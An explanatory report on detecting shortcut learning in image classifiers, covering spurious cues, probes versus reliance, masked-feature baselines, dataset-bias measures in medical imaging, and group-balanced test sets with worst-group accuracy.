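# How to check whether an image classifier relies on shortcuts

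## What shortcut learning is and what researchers recommended against it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cow" or "pneumonia", to a picture. Shortcut learning happens when a classifier gets labels right for a reason its makers did not want. If most of the cows in its training pictures are on pasture, it may learn to detect grass. It then labels ordinary cow photographs correctly but fails when the cow is on a beach. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped such failures from across machine learning under one name. One example was a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Some researchers use the term dataset bias instead, or the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to its questioners' faces.

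### Training, testing and the basic terms

The classifiers in this report are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters. A network turns the pixels of an image into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. During training, an algorithm feeds the network images with known labels, measures how far the scores are from the right answer, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the average error. This procedure doesn't specify how the network should reach the answer, so the network can use any property of the images that helps predict the labels.

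Developers hold some images back from training to test whether the network can handle pictures it has not seen. Usually they split one collection at random, so the training and test images come from the same distribution. The held-back images are then an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test set. An o.o.d. ("out-of-distribution") test set consists of images that differ systematically from the training images. These might be X-rays from another hospital, cows on beaches, or drawings instead of photographs.

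A cue is any property of an image that a model may use, such as shape, texture, background or a metal tag in the corner of an X-ray. A spurious cue is correlated with the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. The intended solution is the decision rule that the task's designers want the model to learn. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data and fails when conditions change. A model relies on a cue if changing only that cue changes the model's output.

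Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task, so it can't be determined from the images alone. Steinmann and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in their survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, with the example of classifying birds as landbirds or waterbirds. The water in the background is a spurious cue if the model is meant to use the bird, but it becomes the relevant cue, and the bird the spurious one, if the model is meant to use the habitat. The survey also separates two origins of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world, since waterbirds spend more time near water. Others come from the way people collected the data, as when every waterbird picture carries one photographer's signature. Collecting more data of the same kind removes neither, and Geirhos and colleagues likewise note that even very large datasets still contain systematic biases.

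### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues illustrated shortcut learning with a toy task, telling stars from moons. In every training image, the stars were in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the top left or bottom right. They trained a small network with three fully connected layers, and it easily classified new images that followed the same pattern. When they tested it on images in which position no longer matched class, its performance fell to random guessing because it had learned the objects' positions and ignored their shapes.

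At least three rules solve the original task: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. All three give the right answer on every training image and every i.i.d. test image, so i.i.d. test scores can't be used to determine which rule a network uses. If a new test set puts each shape in each corner equally often, the location rule is right in only two of the four corners and scores 50%, which is chance for two classes. The shape and pixel-count rules both still score 100%. Each changed test rules out only the shortcuts that its change breaks, so to catch a network that counts pixels, the tester also has to vary the size of the objects.

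The example also explains the authors' classification of decision rules into four nested sets, each lying inside the one before it.

| Set of rules | Training images | I.i.d. test | O.o.d. test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All possible rules | may fail | may fail | may fail | answer "star" whenever there is a white pixel |
| Rules that solve the training data | correct | may fail | may fail | memorise the training pictures |
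| Rules that also solve the i.i.d. test | correct | correct | may fail | go by the corner |
| The intended solution | correct | correct | correct | go by the shape |

A shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails the o.o.d. test, so ordinary testing does not detect it. Ordinary testing does detect overfitting solutions, which work on the training images but fail the i.i.d. test.

The weak point of the scheme is the o.o.d. column, because there are endless ways to change an image and no rule works for all of them. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), a study of how researchers use the word "spurious", found that they rarely say which distributions a model should generalise to. "Fails o.o.d." has no definite meaning until those distributions are specified, so auditors need to choose them and write them down in advance.

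The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version of the article by three of its authors, points out that location and shape are equally valid cues under the training set-up, so there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape. People prefer shape because of what they already know about stars and moons. The architecture can also affect which cue a network learns. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, could not have taken the location shortcut. For less artificial cases, the survey by Steinmann and colleagues lists two common reasons why a network learns a spurious cue instead of the intended one. The spurious cue may be simpler to learn, or it may be less noisy and therefore predict better on the data at hand.

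### Reading a high score

Geirhos and colleagues' first recommendation is about how to interpret results. Researchers use a dataset to test for an ability, and people mistake performance on the dataset for the ability itself. ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, was meant to measure object recognition, but a network can score fairly well on it using local texture. The score only measures how often the network's output matches the labels, and a lookup table could also produce matching output.

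A model can perform like a human without using a human-like method. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with laboratory rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, even though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour. The story comes from a personal communication, so it serves better as an illustration than as evidence. Comparative psychologists have long handled such cases with Morgan's Canon, a rule Lloyd Morgan formulated in 1903, under which an animal's behaviour should not be explained by a higher mental process if a lower one will account for it. Geirhos and colleagues propose a "Morgan's Canon for machine learning", under which nobody should credit a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning adequately explains the result.

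This is a sensible rule about the burden of proof, but it is not evidence that a network is using a shortcut, and the paper says that networks may well acquire high-level abilities. The rule also requires the shortcut explanation to be adequate. A critic who attributes a score of 95% to the background would have to show that the background alone can produce a score close to that, not just that it might have helped.

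Their next recommendation is to try baselines that should fail. If a model with no access to the intended cue does surprisingly well, the dataset permits a shortcut. In one of their examples, a system answered questions about a film without being given the film. A strong baseline doesn't establish whether another model, trained on the complete input, uses the same shortcut.

Geirhos and colleagues also want o.o.d. tests to become standard practice, because testing on i.i.d. data alone cannot distinguish the intended solution from a shortcut. Few would now disagree, but choosing which o.o.d. tests to use is harder.

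### What makes a good changed test

Geirhos and colleagues set three conditions for a good test. First, there must be a clear distribution shift between the old images and the new ones, though people may not be able to see it. One way to check is to train a separate classifier to tell the two sets apart. Second, the test must have a well-defined intended solution. White noise is very different from natural photographs, but it fails this condition because there is no right answer to which animal it shows. Third, most current models should struggle with the test. Geirhos and colleagues argue that many possible tests are uninteresting, so it makes sense to spend limited time and resources on the hard ones.

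Requiring models to struggle is reasonable for a benchmark that a whole field will share, because the benchmark cannot rank models that all get full marks. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) set a similar condition for benchmarks that compare methods of mitigating shortcuts. They require that a conventionally trained model do clearly worse on some groups of images than on others. The standard deviation of accuracy across groups was 12.65 percentage points on Waterbirds, a dataset built on the landbird and waterbird task, and 0.65 on ImageNetBG, a benchmark about image backgrounds. They concluded that ImageNetBG does not meet the condition.

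The condition is harmful in an audit of a single model, where the goal is to find out whether that model relies on a particular cue. If the model passes a fair test, that answers the question, and discarding the test because other models also pass would discard the answer. Selecting tests for difficulty also makes failures harder to interpret, because images can be hard for reasons unrelated to the cue, such as blur, cropping or an odd camera angle. When a model fails on such images, the auditor can't tell whether the shortcut caused the failure.

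A better condition for an audit is that a model that relies on the cue would fail it. An auditor can check this by training a second model on images in which the cue reveals the label, then running it through the same test. If that model passes, the test can't be used to detect reliance on the cue, no matter how many other models score poorly on it.

The demand for a clear shift also needs tightening, because the shift has to be in the suspected cue. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* observes that on many popular o.o.d. benchmarks, models with higher i.i.d. accuracy also have higher o.o.d. accuracy, and ordinary training often beats methods designed for robustness. One would expect otherwise if shortcuts were lowering o.o.d. accuracy. The paper explains that these test sets differ from the training data in many ways but don't change the spurious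 correlation in a direction that hurts, so a model can rely heavily on a shortcut and still do well. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* adds that averaging over a varied set of o.o.d. images can produce the same pattern. It finds coherent subsets of images within widely used benchmarks where the pattern breaks down. One overall o.o.d. average is therefore not enough for an audit.

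### Three claims that people run together

Suppose an auditor suspects that a skin-cancer classifier uses the rulers that doctors sometimes place beside a lesion. She is claiming reliance only if she means that the network's output depends on the ruler, rather than that rulers appear more often in the cancer images or that the network's internal features contain the information that a ruler is there.

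Steinmann and colleagues define a spurious correlation as a property of the data, which makes a shortcut possible. The shortcut occurs only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. The correlation is the easiest to establish, because researchers can check for it by counting.

To establish that information about a cue is inside the network, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the cue from the activity of one of the network's layers. If the probe succeeds, the cue is decodable from that layer. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn against concluding more than that. Neuroscientists met the same problem earlier, when they found that they could decode a seen object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised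 the object.

A linear probe can detect a cue in an image classifier's features even when the classifier doesn't rely on that cue. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a network trained on skin-lesion photographs that contained no microscope lens, so the network could not have learned to associate the lens with anything. The researchers then audited it with nine sets of images, pasting a lens mainly into melanoma images and raising the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94 across the sets. The network did not change, but the importance that a linear probe assigned to the lens rose with the correlation, up to 12% of the total across all candidate cues. This happened because the network's features carry information about melanoma, which also predicts the lens when the two are correlated. The paper's own method, ICON, divides the variation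 in a layer's activity among all the cues at once, and it gave the lens less than 1% in the last two layers.

The training history rules out a learned association with the lens, but the strange black ring might still disturb the output in some other way. Only a comparison of outputs with and without the ring could exclude that. Even so, detecting a cue with a probe does not show that the model relies on it. *Representation Is Not Reliance* (Gröbner, Arnold and Clement, 2026) similarly reports that visual patterns that carried a shortcut in one model remained distinguishable inside another model trained without the shortcut. A network may also encode a cue in a form too complicated for a simple probe to detect, so a probe that finds nothing does not rule out reliance on the cue.

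To establish reliance, one has to change the cue and watch the output. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, write this as a subtraction. Take the class that the model predicts for the original image, and call its score *z*. Remove the cue, keep the rest of the picture as it was, and read off the score for the same class again:

Δ = *z*(original image) − *z*(image without the cue)

A positive Δ means that the cue supported the prediction. Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 6.0 with the lake in the background and 4.5 without it, while the score for "landbird" is 3.0 both times. Then Δ is 1.5, so the model relies on the lake to some degree. An auditor who looked only at labels would miss this, because the predicted label is "waterbird" both times.

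The subtraction is reliable only if the edit removes the cue and changes nothing else, so Wang and Lu discard image pairs in which the removal failed, altered other content or left conspicuous traces. A large Δ is not necessarily a fault. For example, removing the bird's beak would probably lower the score too, but the beak is a legitimate cue. Reliance is a problem when the intended solution wouldn't use the cue, so interpreting Δ depends on what the auditor decided the model was supposed to use.

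### How researchers now group the detection methods

Steinmann and colleagues sort the methods for finding shortcuts into four groups. Methods based on model utility assume that shortcuts are easier to learn than the intended solution. Researchers train a deliberately weak model, for instance, or look at what a network learns early in training, and treat whatever it gets right as a sign of the shortcut. Perturbation methods measure how the model's performance changes when the images are systematically altered. Explanation methods show what the model attends to, often as a heat map over the image, and a person judges whether it makes sense. Causal methods try to estimate the effect of a spurious cue from a model of how the data arose, or from data in which someone has deliberately changed the cue.

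Each group of methods has limitations. Perturbation requires expert knowledge of what to alter, and causal methods need information about the data that auditors often lack. According to the survey, papers rarely state such assumptions, and many of the methods still depend on a person to decide which cues are spurious. The grouping also gives little indication of which of the three claims a method can support. An easily learned cue is at first only a candidate shortcut, and a heat map is indirect evidence that a classifier relies on a cue. Perturbation comes closest to the definition, provided that it alters only one cue.

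An auditor first lists the intended solution and the cues that could replace it, then runs a few baselines to see which cues are strong enough to matter. The next step is to use test sets that break the link between a suspected cue and the label, because these require only the model's predictions. Images in which two cues point to different labels then show which cue the model follows, and editing a single cue measures how much the output depends on it. Attribution maps, which score each pixel or region for its contribution to the output, are best used only once there is a measured effect to compare them with. Finally, the auditor searches for cues missing from the list and tests any new ones with the same kinds of test sets and edits.

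## Stating what the model should use and listing what it might use instead

An audit starts with a written description of the intended solution, detailed enough to settle which cues are legitimate. "Detect melanoma" is too vague because it leaves open how the model should reach its answer. "Detect melanoma from the colour, structure and outline of the lesion" excludes rulers and pen marks, but the auditor still has to decide about the lesion's size, the skin around it and the patient's age. Dermatologists do consider size, since melanomas are usually larger than benign lesions. But Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, point out that photographers follow no guidelines for keeping sizes comparable, so a lesion that looks large in the picture may be small on the skin. They add that the surrounding skin might provide real context for the diagnosis.

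The statement should also specify which part of the image holds the evidence. "Use the lungs" would be wrong for a chest X-ray classifier that has to detect an enlarged heart. It is also doubtful for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs that can stay visible when the lungs are masked. The auditor should make these decisions before seeing any results, because once a model turns out to use the patient's age, it is tempting to decide that age was legitimate.

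### Following the image from the camera to the dataset

Candidate cues come from the way people made and collected the images. The auditor goes through the steps and asks at each one whether something could have differed between the classes:

- the site, including the department within a hospital
- the device and its settings
- the operator, who chooses the angle, distance and position
- the background
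- markings and objects, such as rulers, ink, tubes or text in a corner
- processing, such as cropping, resizing and compression
- the collection that the image came from, with its year and its patients

The device is worth listing separately from the site. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (2024) trained networks to detect COVID-19 on X-rays from two institutions and three device manufacturers. The networks generalised to another institution when its device had the same type of response function, which converts X-ray exposure into pixel values, but not when the type was different.

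Datasets merged from several collections need particular care. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) found that most papers on the subject took all their COVID-19 images from one repository and the other images from elsewhere. In one of the merged datasets, the healthy lungs belonged to children, so a network could have separated the classes by age.

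### Counting how often a cue goes with the label

If the images come with metadata, the auditor can cross-tabulate each candidate with the label, without training a model. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, had X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Their counts give this table:

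| Source | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 14,515 | 27,881 | 34.2% |
| NIH | 1,353 | 110,767 | 1.2% |

A rule that ignores the lungs and rates every Mount Sinai image as more suspicious than every NIH image does well on this collection. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the pneumonia images and 20.1% of the others. For a rule with only two scores, the AUC is

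0.5 + (0.915 − 0.201) / 2 = 0.857

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for the same rule on their test images.

For cues with many possible values, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, use mutual information, which they call the cue's utility:

utility = H(label) − H(label | cue)

H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. H(label | cue) is the uncertainty that remains once the cue is known. In the table above, the uncertainty about pneumonia is 0.48 bits, and knowing the hospital reduces it by about a third, to 0.32. Drenkow and colleagues also adjust the figure for chance and for the number of categories.

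### Predicting the source from the image

A cue that correlates with the label is a possible shortcut only if a network can detect it in the pixels. To check this, the auditor trains a separate network to predict the cue from the image and tests it on held-out images. Zech and colleagues trained a network to predict which hospital an image came from, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 images from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai.

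Drenkow and colleagues combine the two checks. They measure detectability as the mutual information between the true value of the cue and the value that the network predicts. Their results for a collection of 25,331 skin-lesion photographs, with malignant or benign as the label, were:

| Cue | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
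| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year and image size are the strongest candidates, although few people would have thought of them first. The researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same resolution, so the network could not read the original dimensions directly and probably picked up traces of the camera or clinic instead. Skin colour was moderately detectable but had no utility in this collection, meaning that it would not have helped a network predict the label.

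These scores rank the candidates but don't measure how much damage a shortcut could do. To estimate that, Drenkow and colleagues add an artificial mark that is always detectable and set its utility to match that of the real cue. They train a classifier on the marked images, then test it on images in which the mark is paired with the opposite label. The AUC fell by about 0.2 at the utilities they had found in the skin images. This is a worst case, since the real cues are harder to detect than the mark and their correlation with the label would rarely reverse completely.

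Source prediction can mislead when the label predicts the source. If nearly all melanomas come from one clinic, a network can predict the clinic by detecting melanoma. Drenkow and colleagues deal with this by training a separate predictor within each class, so that the disease no longer helps identify the clinic. The auditor still needs an expert's judgement, because a legitimate cue can also score high on both measures.

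### Training a classifier that cannot see the intended feature

Unlike the two checks so far, a baseline with the intended feature removed does not require a named cue. The auditor hides the feature in all training and test images, trains a new classifier on what is left, and compares its score with chance. A score well above chance means that the remaining pixels predict the label, even if nobody knows how.

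For ImageNet, researchers usually take the intended feature to be the shape of the whole object, which is hard to cover up. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) restricts the network instead. Its BagNets are versions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, that process an image in small square patches. A BagNet scores each patch for every class, then averages the scores over the image. Rearranging the patches would not change the average, so a BagNet can't use how an object's parts fit together.

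*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) compared BagNets with an ordinary ResNet-50 on top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's top five guesses from 1,000 classes. Random guessing would score 0.5%.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-by-9-pixel patches | 70.0% |
| BagNet, 17-by-17-pixel patches | 80.3% |
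| BagNet, 33-by-33-pixel patches | 86.4% |
| ResNet-50, unrestricted | 92.9% |

A 9-by-9 patch covers less than 0.2% of a 224-by-224 image. Because each patch has its own score, Brendel and Bethge could also see which patches mattered. The BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold it up for the camera.

The same baseline can be used to check whether a new version of a dataset has removed a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, which destroyed the original textures. The BagNet with the smallest patches reached only 10.0% accuracy when trained and tested on these images, while the unrestricted network reached 79.0%.

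You can often cover the intended feature in a medical image. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, did this in stages. They blacked out the lesion but left its outline, then covered the outline with a black box, and finally enlarged the box to at least 250 by 250 pixels in a 299-by-299 image. They trained and tested a new network at each stage. As a control, they also used completely black images, which gave the expected AUC of 50%.

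The 2020 follow-up repeated the experiment with the background replaced by the average of all the training images. The AUCs on the larger of the two datasets were:

| What the researchers hid | Original background | Average background |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the lesion | 86.3% | 81.5% |
| Lesion, leaving its outline | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| Lesion and outline, under a box | 77.1% | 67.0% |
| The same, under the enlarged box | 71.1% | 59.8% |

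The network still reached 71.1% when the enlarged box covered the lesion. Bissoto and colleagues compared their results with the 67% that 157 German dermatologists had scored on whole images. The comparison is loose because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 pictures and had no chance to learn this dataset's peculiarities.

The right-hand column shows a problem with the method, as the box itself leaked information about the lesion's size and position. After the researchers replaced the background, the boxed images differed in little except the size and position of the box, but the network still scored 67.0%. In the left-hand column, the ordinary box gave a score 27.1 points above chance, and the box alone can account for as much as 17.0 of those points. The auditor should therefore make the mask the same size and put it in the same place in every image. A second run on the masks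 alone will measure how much information they reveal.

Maguolo and Nanni blacked out the centre of chest X-rays, which hid most of the lungs, and trained a network to identify the collection each image came from. The network separated the COVID-19 repository from each of three other collections with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.99. In studies that took all their positive images from that repository, a classifier could have scored as well by recognising the collection as by diagnosing the disease.

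They then trained networks to tell COVID-19 images from the rest, still with the centre blacked out, and tested them on negative images from a collection left out of training. The AUC fell to 0.68 and 0.62 for two of the collections, and to between 0.36 and 0.42 for the third, which consisted of children's X-rays. The networks labelled nearly everything COVID-19, apparently because they had learned to recognise the negative collections used in training and treated anything else as positive. A hidden-feature baseline can therefore score very high on a random split but poorly on images from a new source.

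A baseline should also beat a model that uses only metadata. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) removed a rectangle containing the lungs from X-rays in PadChest, a large Spanish collection. Networks trained on the rest of each image reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.72 and 0.60, so the pixels outside the lungs held information beyond these three variables. To find out whether this information was medical evidence, the researchers showed masked images to a radiology resident, who found 2 of the 35 conditions present. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible. This makes a medical explanation less likely, though one resident's answers can't rule it out.

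A weak baseline does not rule out a shortcut either, because the shortcut may lie inside the region the auditor hid. The same team trained networks to detect glaucoma in retinal photographs with the optic disc masked, and the networks scored 0.58 and 0.44, close to chance. The disc's overall size is not by itself a sign of glaucoma, yet changing the size of the masks strongly affected the networks' scores, including the scores of those trained on the disc alone.

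### Cues that no human would list

To find out what their networks had used when the lesion was hidden, Bissoto and colleagues went through 3,466 images by hand and recorded seven possible shortcuts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches on the skin. None had more than a modest correlation with the diagnosis. The networks may have combined many weak cues, but the researchers thought it more likely that the networks had used differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see.

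In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found cues of this kind in general-purpose photographs. They studied vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, for other programs to use. Cameras and image software leave faint traces in the pixels, and an encoder's features can reveal the JPEG compression settings or the camera's make or aperture.

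These traces can become shortcuts because people photograph different things in different ways. In LAION, a collection of captioned web images, football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The researchers measured such links with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. V between JPEG settings and class was 0.047 in the standard ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. The hospital table above has a V of 0.49. Although both ImageNet values are tiny, encoders trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to the traces.

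The two versions of ImageNet differ in many ways, which leaves room for other explanations, so Stojnić and colleagues also controlled the correlation between class and compression. They assigned each class one of 22 JPEG settings, then recompressed a chosen share of its images with that setting and the rest with a random one. As the share rose, networks trained on the images encoded the settings more strongly, and compression interfered more with their recognition of objects. With strong correlations, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images recompressed in the same pattern, so the shortcut would have raised accuracy on an i.i.d. test.

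Spatial frequencies are another invisible cue. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes in brightness across the whole picture to fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next. Wang and colleagues (2023) described frequency shortcuts, in which a network recognises a class from a few of these waves. A zebra's stripes, for instance, stand out in the frequency spectrum. As Stojnić and colleagues note, researchers have since found such shortcuts in models trained on all of ImageNet. An auditor can look for them with another restricted baseline, a network trained on images filtered to keep only a narrow band of frequencies. If the network does well on images that people can't recognise, the auditor adds that band to the list.

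### Available, encoded or used

A strong baseline proves that a shortcut is available, but a network trained on complete images may ignore it because it has something better.

BagNets' scores show that a shortcut is available in ImageNet, but Brendel and Bethge needed further experiments to learn how much ordinary networks rely on it. When they scrambled images to preserve local textures but destroy overall shapes, the accuracy of VGG-16, an older network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. VGG-16 also did little to combine evidence from distant parts of an image, while deeper and more accurate networks did this more. All of these networks could use the shortcut, but they depended on it to different degrees.

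Race is the most contested case. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, a task radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. The networks reached an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave 0.55, and combining age, sex, disease and body build gave at most 0.65. The networks still succeeded on heavily filtered images, and in most cases one ninth of the image was nearly as good as the whole. Gichoya and colleagues could also predict race from the features of networks trained only to detect disease. They concluded that this creates an enormous risk for medical imaging models, because a model could base its diagnosis on race without anyone noticing.

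Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, accept that a disease network's features contain information about race but dispute that this shows the network uses it. The test for this information is a probe, a new last layer trained to predict race from the frozen network's features. Suppose the network has two unrelated features, *a* and *b*, that vary equally. It could compute disease as *a* + *b* while the probe computes race as *a* − *b*. Both tasks need both features, yet the disease score carries no information about race. If both layers instead weighted the features in the same way, disease and race would be impossible to separate. The probe can predict race in either case, so Glocker and colleagues call a positive result necessary but not sufficient for showing that the model uses race.

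*Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction* (2024) tested whether race could be predicted from the features of three breast density models. The AUCs were between 79% and 83%, with no substantial difference between models that had seen variation in race during training and those that had not. The features therefore carried information about race even in models that could not have learned to associate race with density.

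The other side cites unequal performance, though this can have other causes. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) found age, race and sex encoded in disease models for X-rays, eye images and skin images, and attributed performance gaps between groups to this encoding. On one large X-ray dataset, however, Glocker and colleagues found that a model wrongly reported "no finding" for 23% of Black patients who did have a finding, against a target of 20%. When they resampled the test images so that the groups matched in size, age and rate of disease, the figure fell to 20%. After resampling, the model still detected a smaller share of pleural effusion cases in Black patients (72%) than in White patients (78%). Neither the encoding nor the gaps show whether a model uses race, so race has to stay on the list of candidates until someone tests the model in other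 ways.

One way to test whether a network uses a cue it encodes is to change how strongly the cue correlates with the label in the training data, as Stojnić and colleagues did with compression and Zech and colleagues did with hospitals. Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. In some sets the rate was 5% at both hospitals, and in others it was 9% at one and 1% at the other. Networks trained on the sets with unequal rates scored higher on new images from the same two hospitals, but not on X-rays from Indiana. Since the sets differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from, this is good evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia.

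## Test sets in which the suspected cue no longer predicts the label

To find out whether a classifier relies on one of the suspected cues, the auditor can test it on images in which that cue carries no information about the label. A model that depends on the cue will make more mistakes on images where the cue usually goes with a different class. This test also works on commercial models whose internals outsiders can't inspect.

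### Building the test set

The auditor builds a test set that includes every combination of label and cue. For a classifier that tells cows from camels, with the background as the suspected cue, there are four combinations: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. Cows on grass and camels on sand are easy to find, so most of the work is getting images of the other two. Once each animal appears equally often on each background, a model that uses only the background scores 50%, as the location rule did with the stars and moons.

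The auditor then works out the accuracy in each cell. The lowest of these figures is the worst-group accuracy. An invented example shows why she needs it:

| Background | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual for the animal | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Unusual for the animal | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All images | 1,000 | 951 | 95.1% |

The average accuracy looks excellent because only 5% of the images have an unusual background. The same model would score 69% on a test set with equal numbers of usual and unusual backgrounds. Unlike the average, the accuracy within a cell doesn't depend on the proportion of each.

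The "unusual" row still merges two cells. Suppose the model classified 15 of 25 cows on sand correctly but only 5 of 25 camels on grass. The worst-group accuracy would be 20%, but the merged accuracy of 40% hides that the model labels most camels on grass as cows.

### How many images a cell needs

Fifty images give only a rough idea of the accuracy in a cell. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty. For an observed accuracy *p* on *n* images, the 95% interval is

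[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ), with *z* = 1.96

If the observed accuracy stays at 40%, the interval narrows like this:

| Images in the cell | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 50 | 28% to 54% |
| 100 | 31% to 50% |
| 200 | 33% to 47% |
| 400 | 35% to 45% |
| 1,000 | 37% to 43% |

Fifty images are enough to show that the model in the example does worse on unusual backgrounds, because the interval for its accuracy on the 950 images with usual backgrounds runs from 97% to 99%. But fifty images are too few to measure how much worse it does, or to tell whether a retrained model has improved from 40% to 50%.

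To plan a test, the auditor can use a simpler approximation, *n* ≈ 3.84 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *w*², where *w* is the margin of error she will accept on either side. If *p* is 40% and the margin is 5 points, she needs 369 images. Halving the margin requires four times as many. If one picture in twenty has an unusual background, she would have to sample about 8,000 pictures at random to find 400 of them, so it is better to search for them specifically. The formula assumes that the images are independent, so ten video frames of the same camel don't count as ten images, and neither does one cut-out camel pasted onto ten patches of grass.

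Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low when there are many small cells. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of eight cells of 62 images, the lowest of the eight observed accuracies will average about 84% by chance alone. To avoid this bias, the auditor can use half of the images to identify the worst cell and the other half to measure its accuracy.

### Where the images come from

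If photographs of the rare combinations don't exist, the auditor can make them by pasting objects onto different backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset this way in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut waterbirds and landbirds out of photographs along hand-marked outlines and pasted them onto pictures of water (oceans and lakes) or land (forests). In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird had the matching background, which left 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 images. In the test set, half of each kind were on water and half on land, because there would otherwise have been too few images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them.

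A conventionally trained ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. Sagawa and colleagues weighted each cell in the average by its share of the training set, to estimate accuracy on an i.i.d. test set. A cell with 56 of the 4,795 training images has a weight of 1.2%, so a fall from 100% to 60% in that cell would lower the average by only about half a percentage point.

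Two models with the same architecture and training data can have similar average accuracy but very different worst-group accuracy. In an older comparison, a model whose training was stopped early had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. A model trained with a strong penalty on large parameters had 95.7% and 21.3%. An auditor therefore has to measure worst-group accuracy on the model she is auditing, because she can't infer it from the training data or from another model's results.

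Pasting leaves traces of its own, such as hard edges and mismatched lighting, and these can lower accuracy too. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, dealt with this by pasting in both conditions. Their dataset, ImageNet-9, groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images in each. In the version called Mixed-Same, every object gets a background from another image of its own class. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a random class. Both versions contain cut-and-paste traces, so the difference between them measures the effect of the background's class:

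background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower on Mixed-Rand than on Mixed-Same for models trained on ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points lower for models trained only on the nine classes. One ImageNet-trained model scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. Someone who compared Mixed-Rand only with the originals would have attributed the whole 19.9-point drop to the background, although 13.9 points of it also occurred on Mixed-Same, the control.

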